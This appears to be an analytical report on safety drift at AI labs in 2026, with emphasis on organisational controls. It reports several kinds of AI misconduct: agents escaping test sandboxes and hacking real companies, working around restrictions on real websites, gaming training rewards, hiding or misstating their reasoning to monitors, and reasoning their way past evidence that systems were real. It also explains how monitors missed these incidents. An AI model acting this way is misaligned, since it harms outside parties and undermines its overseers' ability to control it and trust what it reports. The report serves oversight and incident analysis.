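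Anthropic's first review also missed an incident. The company had used an AI agent to search for tests with possible internet access, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR, and then found a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A company's count of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how it searches.

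In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that claim on 9 September, after researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked in most variations and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

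According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later as a result of misaligned behavior. This distinction affects who learns about the next warning sign, because a security team can fix a vulnerability without telling the people who train the model that the model went looking for one.

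Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behavior and described them in its published model assessments. For instance, an earlier model had recklessly searched a system for users' login details. As in the O-ring history, the company knew about a flaw whose consequences had so far been small. But Anthropic had published the flaw instead of losing track of it. It also says its tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

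In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay suggests that Anthropic still had trouble noticing minor incidents after its summer reviews.

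Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* in August and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* in September. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other companies reporting troubling events of their own after OpenAI's disclosure. The large number of cases reported that summer may partly reflect more searching, since at least one of them had happened in January.

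### Does drift explain these incidents?

The strongest evidence of drift at OpenAI is that testing continued or resumed after the sightings in late May, the alert in June and the server failure in July. Before July, no known serious harm to another company had followed any of these signs. This looks like the start of normalization of deviance, although it happened over weeks, compared with years at NASA. OpenAI has not shown that the same people saw all the signs.

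A sudden jump in ability would explain some of the events better than safety drift. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested, and cooperated in ways the company hadn't expected. The range of safe practices may therefore have narrowed while the rules stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that models had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so the breach could simply be the result of combining the two.

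OpenAI still had some warning despite the jump in the agents' ability. The first message board required no hacking, because agents used a login that OpenAI had given them, and serious communication between agents increased during training. The jump can explain why the safeguards failed, but not why the run continued after staff had recognized what the agents were doing.

The breach also has features of an ordinary security failure. Many agents shared one login, and a single server connected environments that were supposed to be separate. Security engineers were warning against such arrangements long before AI agents existed. To show that this was drift, investigators would need evidence that OpenAI had once isolated or monitored its tests more strictly and then gradually relaxed those controls. The public account contains no such evidence. OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from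 "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", which is close to Rasmussen's model, but it doesn't identify any such changes behind the breach.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor explains Anthropic's four main incidents better than safety drift does. All four took place in that contractor's environments, which had internet access by mistake. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had gradually loosened their isolation. But the misunderstanding can't explain why nobody noticed for months, or why models differed so much in how they responded to signs that they had reached real systems.

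These explanations are compatible. OpenAI tested more capable agents on a weakly separated system, and the staff who noticed the problem did not get a warning to anyone who would have stopped the tests. At Anthropic, a mistake went unnoticed because two companies relied on each other. The drift account seems to best explain OpenAI's decisions between late May and 7 July, and to least explain how Anthropic's connection came to be open.

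There were probably other missed signals. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about misaligned activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A review of past activity had found these cases, which suggests that staff had heard about only a small share of near misses when they happened. In the release example, a company in that position can move a long way toward the boundary while its reports stay steady.

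### Where the records show pressure

The employees' emails are the best evidence that time pressure affected safety at OpenAI. They give the release schedule as the reason for not adding monitoring during tests. The *Times* viewed the emails, so the claim doesn't rest only on the employees' memory.

Still, the exchange took place months before the breach and was not about the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice on 27 June or why tests resumed on 7 July rather than later. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so its own launch date cannot have been the reason. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, was taking the same test.

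Workload could also explain the advice. OpenAI has not published how many people were on call or how many other alerts they were handling, and the accounts do not describe pressure to save money. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the team was tired, was rushed or simply misjudged the danger.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The concerns were mainly about outsiders obtaining OpenAI's technology, so they show a longer pattern of priorities but not a cause of the July breach.

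OpenAI disputes that it ignores warnings. Its spokesperson said that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, and that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the *Times* article. Employees told the *Times* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. This helps to fill in the upper part of the AcciMap, but it doesn't establish that either of them heard about the message board before July.

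Anthropic does not mention commercial pressure in its accounts of its test incidents. It says its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis, which contributed to its missing the January incident and giving the mistaken explanation. Disclosing quickly probably did more good than harm, since Anthropic publicly corrected both errors within six weeks. But because a quick analysis can contain such errors, outsiders should treat a company's first explanation of an incident as provisional.

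### From tests to shipped products

Most of these incidents happened during tests in which the companies had deliberately turned off some safeguards. Agents in shipped products normally work under more restrictions, and few customers ask them to break into software. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent will attack someone.

Both companies later tried to measure the difference. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack outside the task more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that its safeguards against hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. The results are encouraging, but each company tested its own protections against incidents it already understood.

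Even if safeguards prevent most attacks by agents, a popular product can still produce many. Suppose 10% of agents given an impossible task attack systems outside the task, and product safeguards reduce this to 0.1%. A million impossible tasks would still lead to 1,000 attacks. The real number could be far lower, because most customers' tasks are possible and harmless. A company could estimate it by giving its shipped agents ordinary tasks with missing files or broken tools and counting how often they stop and ask for help.

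Some of the evidence didn't come from hacking tests. The false police tip came from a released model, and Anthropic's October report also covered everyday internal use. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many cases such a list leaves out, so it can't be used to calculate a rate, but it makes the behavior harder to dismiss as an accident of one badly designed test.

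Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. This finding applies directly to products that use one AI model to monitor another. It supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, though a monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning may miss other signs of trouble.

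How a company handles warning signs may carry over to its products more easily than the attack rates do. OpenAI's staff could trace an alert to a single test and read the agents' messages, but the warning still did not reach the leaders who needed it. With a shipped agent, the first signs may be spread across customers who each see one odd action, and the company may have no right to read their files. If customer support records each case as a separate software bug, nobody may notice that the agent is behaving the same way everywhere.

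## What staff can and cannot reveal about drift

The people who build and test agents can see skipped checks and ignored alerts long before their company publishes anything about them. Outsiders learn what these staff know mainly when they resign and explain why, talk to reporters anonymously, raise concerns inside the company that later become public, or answer surveys.

Most of this testimony describes only how careful a company is now. To show drift, a witness has to compare the same practice at two different times, because a company that has always been careless is dangerous but hasn't drifted.

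### Public departures since 2024

The best-known early departures were from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. His statement is direct testimony of drift because he was describing a change over several years, but it includes no measurements.

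Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same spring, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, according to Fortune (2024). He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. William Saunders, another former member of Leike's team, told a US Senate subcommittee that September that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let hundreds of engineers steal the company's most advanced models. An investigator could check Saunders's claim against access records, so it is more useful than a general complaint about culture.

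There seem to have been fewer prominent cases in 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, announced his departure that January and called the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025).

The departures spread to more companies in February 2026, when at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026). Their reasons varied, so counting all four as safety protests would overstate the evidence. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions but didn't say exactly why he was leaving. The other two were xAI co-founders.

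Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was more explicit. He had researched how to train models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building, and that more senior employees are more worried. The other, Evan Hubinger, said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone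 to slow the AI race* (2026).

People who leave are not typical of the staff, so what they write when they resign is a poor guide to how common alarm is within the company. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are alarmed about safety, and that in a year 5% of the alarmed employees resign publicly, compared with 0.1% of the others. About six people resign publicly, and five of them are alarmed. If alarm spreads to 500 employees, about 25 resign publicly, nearly all of them alarmed. The resignation letters would read much the same in both years, although alarm had become five times as common. The number of letters would reflect the change only if alarmed employees remained equally likely to resign publicly.

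That likelihood probably changed between 2024 and 2026. The companies grew, reporters paid more attention, and someone who resigned after the Hugging Face breach could expect a larger audience. Money also affects it. Staff who hold stock have a reason not to harm the company's value, but once they can sell their shares, they can more easily afford to leave. Anthropic's listing could therefore lead to many departures that have little to do with safety.

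David Robinson's departure from OpenAI offers the best chance to look for drift. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). He wants safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

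Robinson's criticism is mostly about the level of care, and he may have raised his own standards as the models became more capable. But someone who oversaw 12 reports could say how many days the first and the twelfth took, and which questions were still unanswered at each launch. Interviewers could ask every departing employee for comparisons like these.

### The Axios account of November 2026

Employees who stay can speak anonymously, which lowers the risk to their jobs but makes it harder for readers to judge what they know. The most extensive recent account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026), draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models.

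The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They gave two main reasons. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also teaches it to find ways around the rules, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

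Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

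The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grievance. But the article doesn't report how many sources were at each company, how many had worked with the models themselves, or how many employees disagreed. Some sources for the wider debate were outside the two companies. In August, Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had quoted one anonymous source on researchers' "real concern" after the Hugging Face breach. The increase from one source to two dozen may reflect a longer reporting effort as much as growing concern.

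The account also only partly fits the drift model. In normalization of deviance, people stop being alarmed, whereas these employees had become more alarmed. In Rasmussen's terms, their perceived boundary had moved inward. The companies had also not released the models, so their release decisions were still consistent with the employees' concerns. Releasing one of these models later without a new safeguard or test result that answers the objections would be evidence of drift. Heavier internal use would be another warning sign, since the employees' doubts about control apply there too.

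### Raising a concern inside the company

A written complaint has a date and a recipient, so investigators can later check who knew what. Because two OpenAI employees put their warning about monitoring in emails, the *New York Times* could report both the warning and the executives' answer. Such records miss concerns that staff never wrote down, and they can't inform executives who never receive them, as happened with the findings about the agents' message board.

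Whether people write things down depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. At about the time of Robinson's essay, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the dispute. Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach, said he was told only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, access she had been given for recruiting and had asked IT to remove.

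OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. Either way, other employees will decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened.

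In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also write that until the firings, they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. That differs from Kokotajlo's account of 2024 and seems at odds with Robinson's essay. But Robinson and his fired colleagues could both be right, since staff may be free to object even if their objections rarely delay a launch.

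OpenAI has said it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups. If the company counts internal safety reports, it could compare the months before and after the firings. A steep fall would resemble the drop in near-collision reports after American pilots lost their immunity for making them.

#### What whistleblower protection covers

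California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

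The act has gaps that matter for drift. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who notices a strange message on a server. It covers reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to reporters or an outside evaluator such as METR. A company that loosens its practices gradually may also break no law, and create no danger specific enough for a report to be protected, until very late.

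The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, is broader in some ways. It includes contractors and former staff, and it can protect someone who goes public after authorities fail to act. But it still requires a suspected breach of law. Anthropic's listing gives its US employees some extra protection, because federal law forbids public companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud. That could help an employee who believes the company has misled investors about safety, but not one who only thinks its tests are too short.

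Company policy can give some protection to staff who raise concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, and later published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 safety framework promised not to use such agreements in ways that discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. These policies remove one penalty for speaking, but current employees can still fear losing a promotion or their job.

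### Surveys of safety climate

Surveys can reach employees who neither quit nor complain. Researchers have used them to measure safety climate, the shared view among staff of how much their organization really values safety, since Dov Zohar surveyed Israeli factories in 1980. Many American hospitals have used a questionnaire from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Its original version asks staff how much they agree with statements such as "Staff feel like their mistakes are held against them" and "It is just by chance that more serious mistakes don't happen around here".

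Safety climate scores predict accidents only modestly. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. The correlations were roughly −0.2 to −0.3, so differences in climate would account for about 4% to 9% of the variation in injuries. The prediction also weakened over longer periods. Staff views of management's commitment to safety were the most reliable predictor.

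It also matters which staff answer a survey. In a 2009 study of 91 American hospitals, Sara Singer and colleagues found that hospitals where frontline staff rated the safety climate higher had fewer of certain avoidable complications. Senior managers' ratings did not predict those complications. An AI company that surveyed only its executives would probably learn little about its risk.

These studies cover fairly common injuries and complications, and catastrophes are too rare for a similar calculation. However, in March 2010, consultants from Lloyd's Register surveyed workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, weeks before an explosion killed 11 of them. The consultants judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. But 46% of the crew surveyed felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, which a good overall score could easily hide.

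Staff surveys are less reliable when an organization has drifted, because the staff may have drifted with it. In 1985, NASA's engineers would probably have said, sincerely, that they took O-ring erosion seriously. A company can partly correct for this by asking for facts as well as opinions, such as how many planned tests a team skipped before its last release. It can also compare the answers of recent hires with those of long-serving staff. If newcomers are regularly shocked by something that nobody else mentions, the others may have got used to it.

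No leading AI company appears to have published a safety climate survey. The closest substitute is a July 2026 petition in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. The petition shows that concern extended beyond a few people who quit, but nobody knows how many employees read it and disagreed, or agreed but were afraid to sign. A survey would also cover daily work, such as whether people feel able to delay a launch.

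### Counting objections and answers

A company could learn more from its own records of disagreement. It could start by tracking how many safety objections staff raise per release, how many receive a written answer, how long the answers take, and how many objections change a decision. It should compare response times with the time left before launch, since an answer that takes ten days is of little use if the product ships in seven.

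The number of objections is easy to misread. Suppose two companies each received 20 objections per release last year and 8 this year. The table uses invented numbers and adds the near misses each company found by searching a fixed sample of agent logs.

| Average per release | Both companies last year | Company A this year | Company B this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections raised | 20 | 8 | 8 |
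| Answered in writing before launch | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Typical days to answer | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Decisions changed | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Near misses found in logs | 12 | 5 | 12 |

At Company A, near misses fell along with objections, and one objection in four still changed a decision. Its staff probably had less to object to. Company B had as many near misses as before, but its staff raised less than half as many objections and got fewer and slower answers. They may have concluded that objecting was pointless or dangerous, or they may have stopped seeing the near misses as a problem. Interviews with people who used to object could help distinguish these explanations.

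Like a rise in near-miss reports, a rise in staff objections is ambiguous, because staff may object more simply once a manager begins to answer them. A company also shouldn't aim for every objection to change a decision, since people might then raise only the ones they were sure to win.

Small counts also vary by chance. If a company averages five changed decisions per release and they occur independently, about one release in eight will have two or fewer. The company should therefore track these counts over many releases. It should also record how serious each objection was, because one ignored warning about an agent with administrator access can matter more than twenty answered complaints about wording.

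## Ways a company can slow or stop itself

An employee's objection can delay a release only if someone with the power to delay it is willing to do so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with earlier industrial disasters and argues that an organization has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Otherwise, staff have to win the same argument again before each launch, against colleagues who have a deadline to meet.

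A company can make that agreement in several ways. Each counters the pressure for speed but can weaken while still looking intact to outsiders.

### A safety team that can say no

A safety team can block a release if the launch needs its signature and the team can refuse without asking the people who want to launch. The team also needs its own reporting line, for example to a board committee, so that a product manager doesn't decide its budget or its members' pay. NASA's safety staff lacked this protection after *Challenger*, because their funding came from the activities they oversaw.

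Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the ways AI companies repeat old mistakes. They also describe symbolic compliance, in which people follow risk management steps just for the sake of following them. A company can review every launch and sign a form each time without the review ever changing a decision.

One recommendation is to give some people the job of imagining the worst and attacking the company's safety claims. But in experiments, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the criticism as an exercise. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

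A safety team can also find a problem and then back down. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would badly hurt the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

### Results from submarines, hospitals and an oil rig

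The US Navy probably has the best record with an independent safety function. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, which certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface after flooding. Program managers control cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a third group checks the evidence that the work meets the rules.

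The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost one since, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy had cut safety-critical work from *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner. They treat this as an example of a rush culture, in which people make up for delays by taking time from safety work. The Navy doesn't count *Scorpion* as certified under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, so by its count it has never lost a certified submarine. Better technology must explain part of the improvement, since some of the early losses were primitive boats from the 1910s and 1920s.

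Stop-work authority lets the people doing a job halt it. Peter Pronovost and colleagues tested a version in Michigan hospitals and published the results in 2006. Doctors followed a short checklist when they inserted a catheter into a large vein, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Across 103 intensive care units, bloodstream infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

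The Michigan study had no control group, and its design can't separate the effect of the nurses' authority from the effects of the checklist and training. When England ran a similar program, infections fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days, but they also fell in units that hadn't yet started the program. Stop-work authority may therefore have contributed less to the Michigan results than it appears.

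The authority to stop work does little good if people are afraid to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon could stop any job they thought was unsafe, but nobody did on the day of the explosion, despite several warnings. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that this failure contributed to the disaster. A survey of the crew weeks earlier had already pointed to fear of reprisals.

### Expanding only on good evidence

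In a staged release, a company first gives a feature to a small share of users, then expands access in steps. This offers more protection if the company waits for evidence of safety before each step than if it expands unless it sees a problem.

Suppose a company accepts at most 20 unauthorized agent actions per million tasks, and the first stage covers 500,000 tasks. A feature exactly at the limit would average ten such actions in that stage. If the company expands when it counts ten or fewer, that feature passes 58% of the time. If it instead requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, it can expand only when it counts four or fewer, and the same feature passes only 3% of the time.

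| True rate per million tasks | Passes if ten or fewer are allowed | Passes if four or fewer are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10 | 99% | 44% |
| 20 | 58% | 3% |

Under the stricter rule, a feature at half the limit fails more often than it passes, and the company then has to collect more data or improve the feature. That gives managers a reason to move features to the next stage after a fixed time, such as two weeks, whatever the results. Early results can also be misleading if the first users are unusually careful or give the agent easier work.

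Kroll and colleagues discuss the assurance case, a written argument that divides a safety claim into limited parts and states the evidence for each. It can also name the people who make, challenge and judge each claim. This makes shortcuts easier to spot, such as a company expanding a feature because two weeks had passed.

#### Spare hours for testers

Staged release also needs testers who have time to look at the results, and a little spare time can greatly shorten the wait for a test. In queueing theory, if a single team is busy for a share *ρ* of its time, requests arrive at random and tests vary widely in length, the average wait before a test begins is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the length of an average test. If tests average two days, the average wait is eight days when the team is busy 80% of the time, 18 days at 90%, and 38 days at 95%.

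A manager who raises a testing team's workload from 80% to 90% of capacity gets an eighth more testing but more than doubles the wait for a test. The extra testing shows up in the budget right away, while other teams facing the longer wait are tempted to launch without a test. A company that wants to keep some of its testers' time free could cap their workload and delay new features when they reach the cap.

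### Paying people to stop

Bonuses can undo these measures by rewarding managers for launching on time. Suppose a manager would get $50,000 for an on-time launch, and a doubtful release has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. Stopping the release means losing the $50,000. For the risk to outweigh the bonus, an accident would have to cost the manager personally more than $1 million, since 5% of $1 million is $50,000. Few companies impose penalties close to that size. It is easier to pay the same bonus for a well-founded stop as for a launch.

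Rewarding low accident counts is a poor way to get a company to slow down or stop. In April 2010, eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean. The company still gave its executives safety bonuses for that year and described it as its best ever for safety, because its overall incident statistics were good.

A company should also reward staff for some stops that turn out to be false alarms, or they will wait until they are certain before stopping work. Bonuses may lead staff to stop work over trivial concerns, so somebody has to judge whether each concern was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Promotions probably matter more than bonuses. If the people who delayed launches are still in the same jobs three years later, their colleagues will notice and may be less willing to delay a launch themselves.

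### An error budget for unauthorized actions

Software engineers at Google popularized the error budget, a preset allowance of failures that reduces arguments about whether to stop. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail 0.1% of the time. Its developers can release changes until they use up that allowance, and then they stop releasing new features and work on reliability.

The limit of 20 unauthorized actions per million tasks can serve as an error budget once an agent is in general use. At 500,000 tasks a month, the budget is ten actions. If the company finds seven in the first ten days, it is on pace for 21 in a 30-day month. On day ten, with three actions left in the budget, the company therefore stops adding customers, tools and permissions until it has found the cause.

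Stopping expansion may not be enough. At seven unauthorized actions every ten days, existing users' agents would use up the rest of the allowance by about day 14. To stay within it, the company would have to cut the daily rate by nearly 80%, perhaps by requiring human approval for the type of action that went wrong. If the tenth unauthorized action still comes early, the company returns the feature to an earlier release stage.

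Chance affects these counts too. The table shows how often each alarm would sound if unauthorized actions happened independently and at a steady rate.

| True average per month | Seven or more in ten days | Ten or more in the month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 5% | 54% |
| 20 | 50% | 99.5% |

The early check rarely stops a good feature, but it misses half the features that are twice as bad as the limit. The monthly count catches nearly all of those, but only later. A company that projected from the first day would do much worse, because one unauthorized action that day projects to 30 a month. Even a feature averaging five a month would have about a 15% chance of being stopped that day.

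An error budget made for outages needs some changes for agents. Each hour of downtime does roughly similar harm, but one deleted customer database can do more harm than a hundred unwanted file edits, so the most severe actions should have a budget of zero. A limit per task also lets total harm grow with the business. At five million tasks a month, the same rule would allow 100 unauthorized actions, so the company may want a fixed ceiling as well. The company can also count only the unauthorized actions it detects. If its monitoring finds half of them, a count of seven means about 14 occurred.

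#### Who may override the rule

A rule without exceptions will eventually block something urgent, such as a security fix. Google's published example of an error budget policy exempts security fixes and the most urgent problems, and sends disagreements to the chief technology officer. For an agent, decisions about exceptions should go to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. For instance, a company could require the head of safety and one named executive to agree to any exception, but let any engineer on duty stop the expansion alone.

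Each override needs a record of who approved it, the count at that moment, the reason, the evidence and its expiry date. Somebody should later add the outcome. The board can then see whether the company overrode one stop in ten or nine in ten, and that rate is itself a boundary marker. The company should also forbid raising the limit mid-month, because that would have the effect of an override without appearing in the record.

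#### Stops that can't wait for a monthly count

Companies need a faster rule for an agent that is breaking into another company's servers. Since August, OpenAI's monitoring has paged its researchers and security engineers for the most severe alerts. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

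The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof from June, when on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. It may also pause testing for much less time than stopping after every alert. In the earlier example with 200 alerts for each real breach, pausing for half a day after each alert added up to 100 days. If responders could clear 190 of those alerts within half an hour, the remaining ten pauses would take five days.

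The weak point is the decision to dismiss an alert as false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar system for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. Automated monitors flagged faulty practice tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It has also installed a classifier in its riskier tests and training to stop an agent that tries to escape. In the tests, the classifier blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human.

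### What the two companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their own work during the year. The table lists the main cases and any conditions the companies have stated for restarting.

| Company and start | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | New certification of every repaired task |
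| Anthropic, 23 July | Cybersecurity evaluations | Running again by 31 August | Better monitoring and isolation; new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, after the July findings | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new classifier, or review by hand |
| Anthropic, October | Live internet access in internal evaluations | No confirmed end date | Not confirmed |
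| OpenAI, July | Research runs that could execute code or use the internet | Varied | A separate check of each type of work |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, by 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | More evidence that its models behave as intended |
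| OpenAI, autumn | Training of its most capable models | Under eight weeks; over by 23 October | Training environments without internet access |

Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began reviewing old test records, before it had confirmed any incident. Outside testers could resume only after they agreed to several practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports the October suspension, which followed cases in which Claude had submitted forms on real websites. Anthropic was willing to stop over these cases even though it considered them much less severe than the July incidents.

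OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It says its overall response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Fortune notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August hold.

The autumn pause followed another containment failure. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed both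 training and internal use of its most advanced systems.

OpenAI needed a second pause within months, which suggests that its first restart conditions were too weak or that it hadn't applied them everywhere. It had made a similar mistake on 7 July, when it resumed testing after repairing one server. But finding escape routes before a restart is a stronger condition than closing the one agents used last time.

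In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the average engineer was away for two to three months, the effort took roughly 25 to 38 engineer-years. In February, the company had also discarded three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview, after it noticed the model learning to game its rewards.

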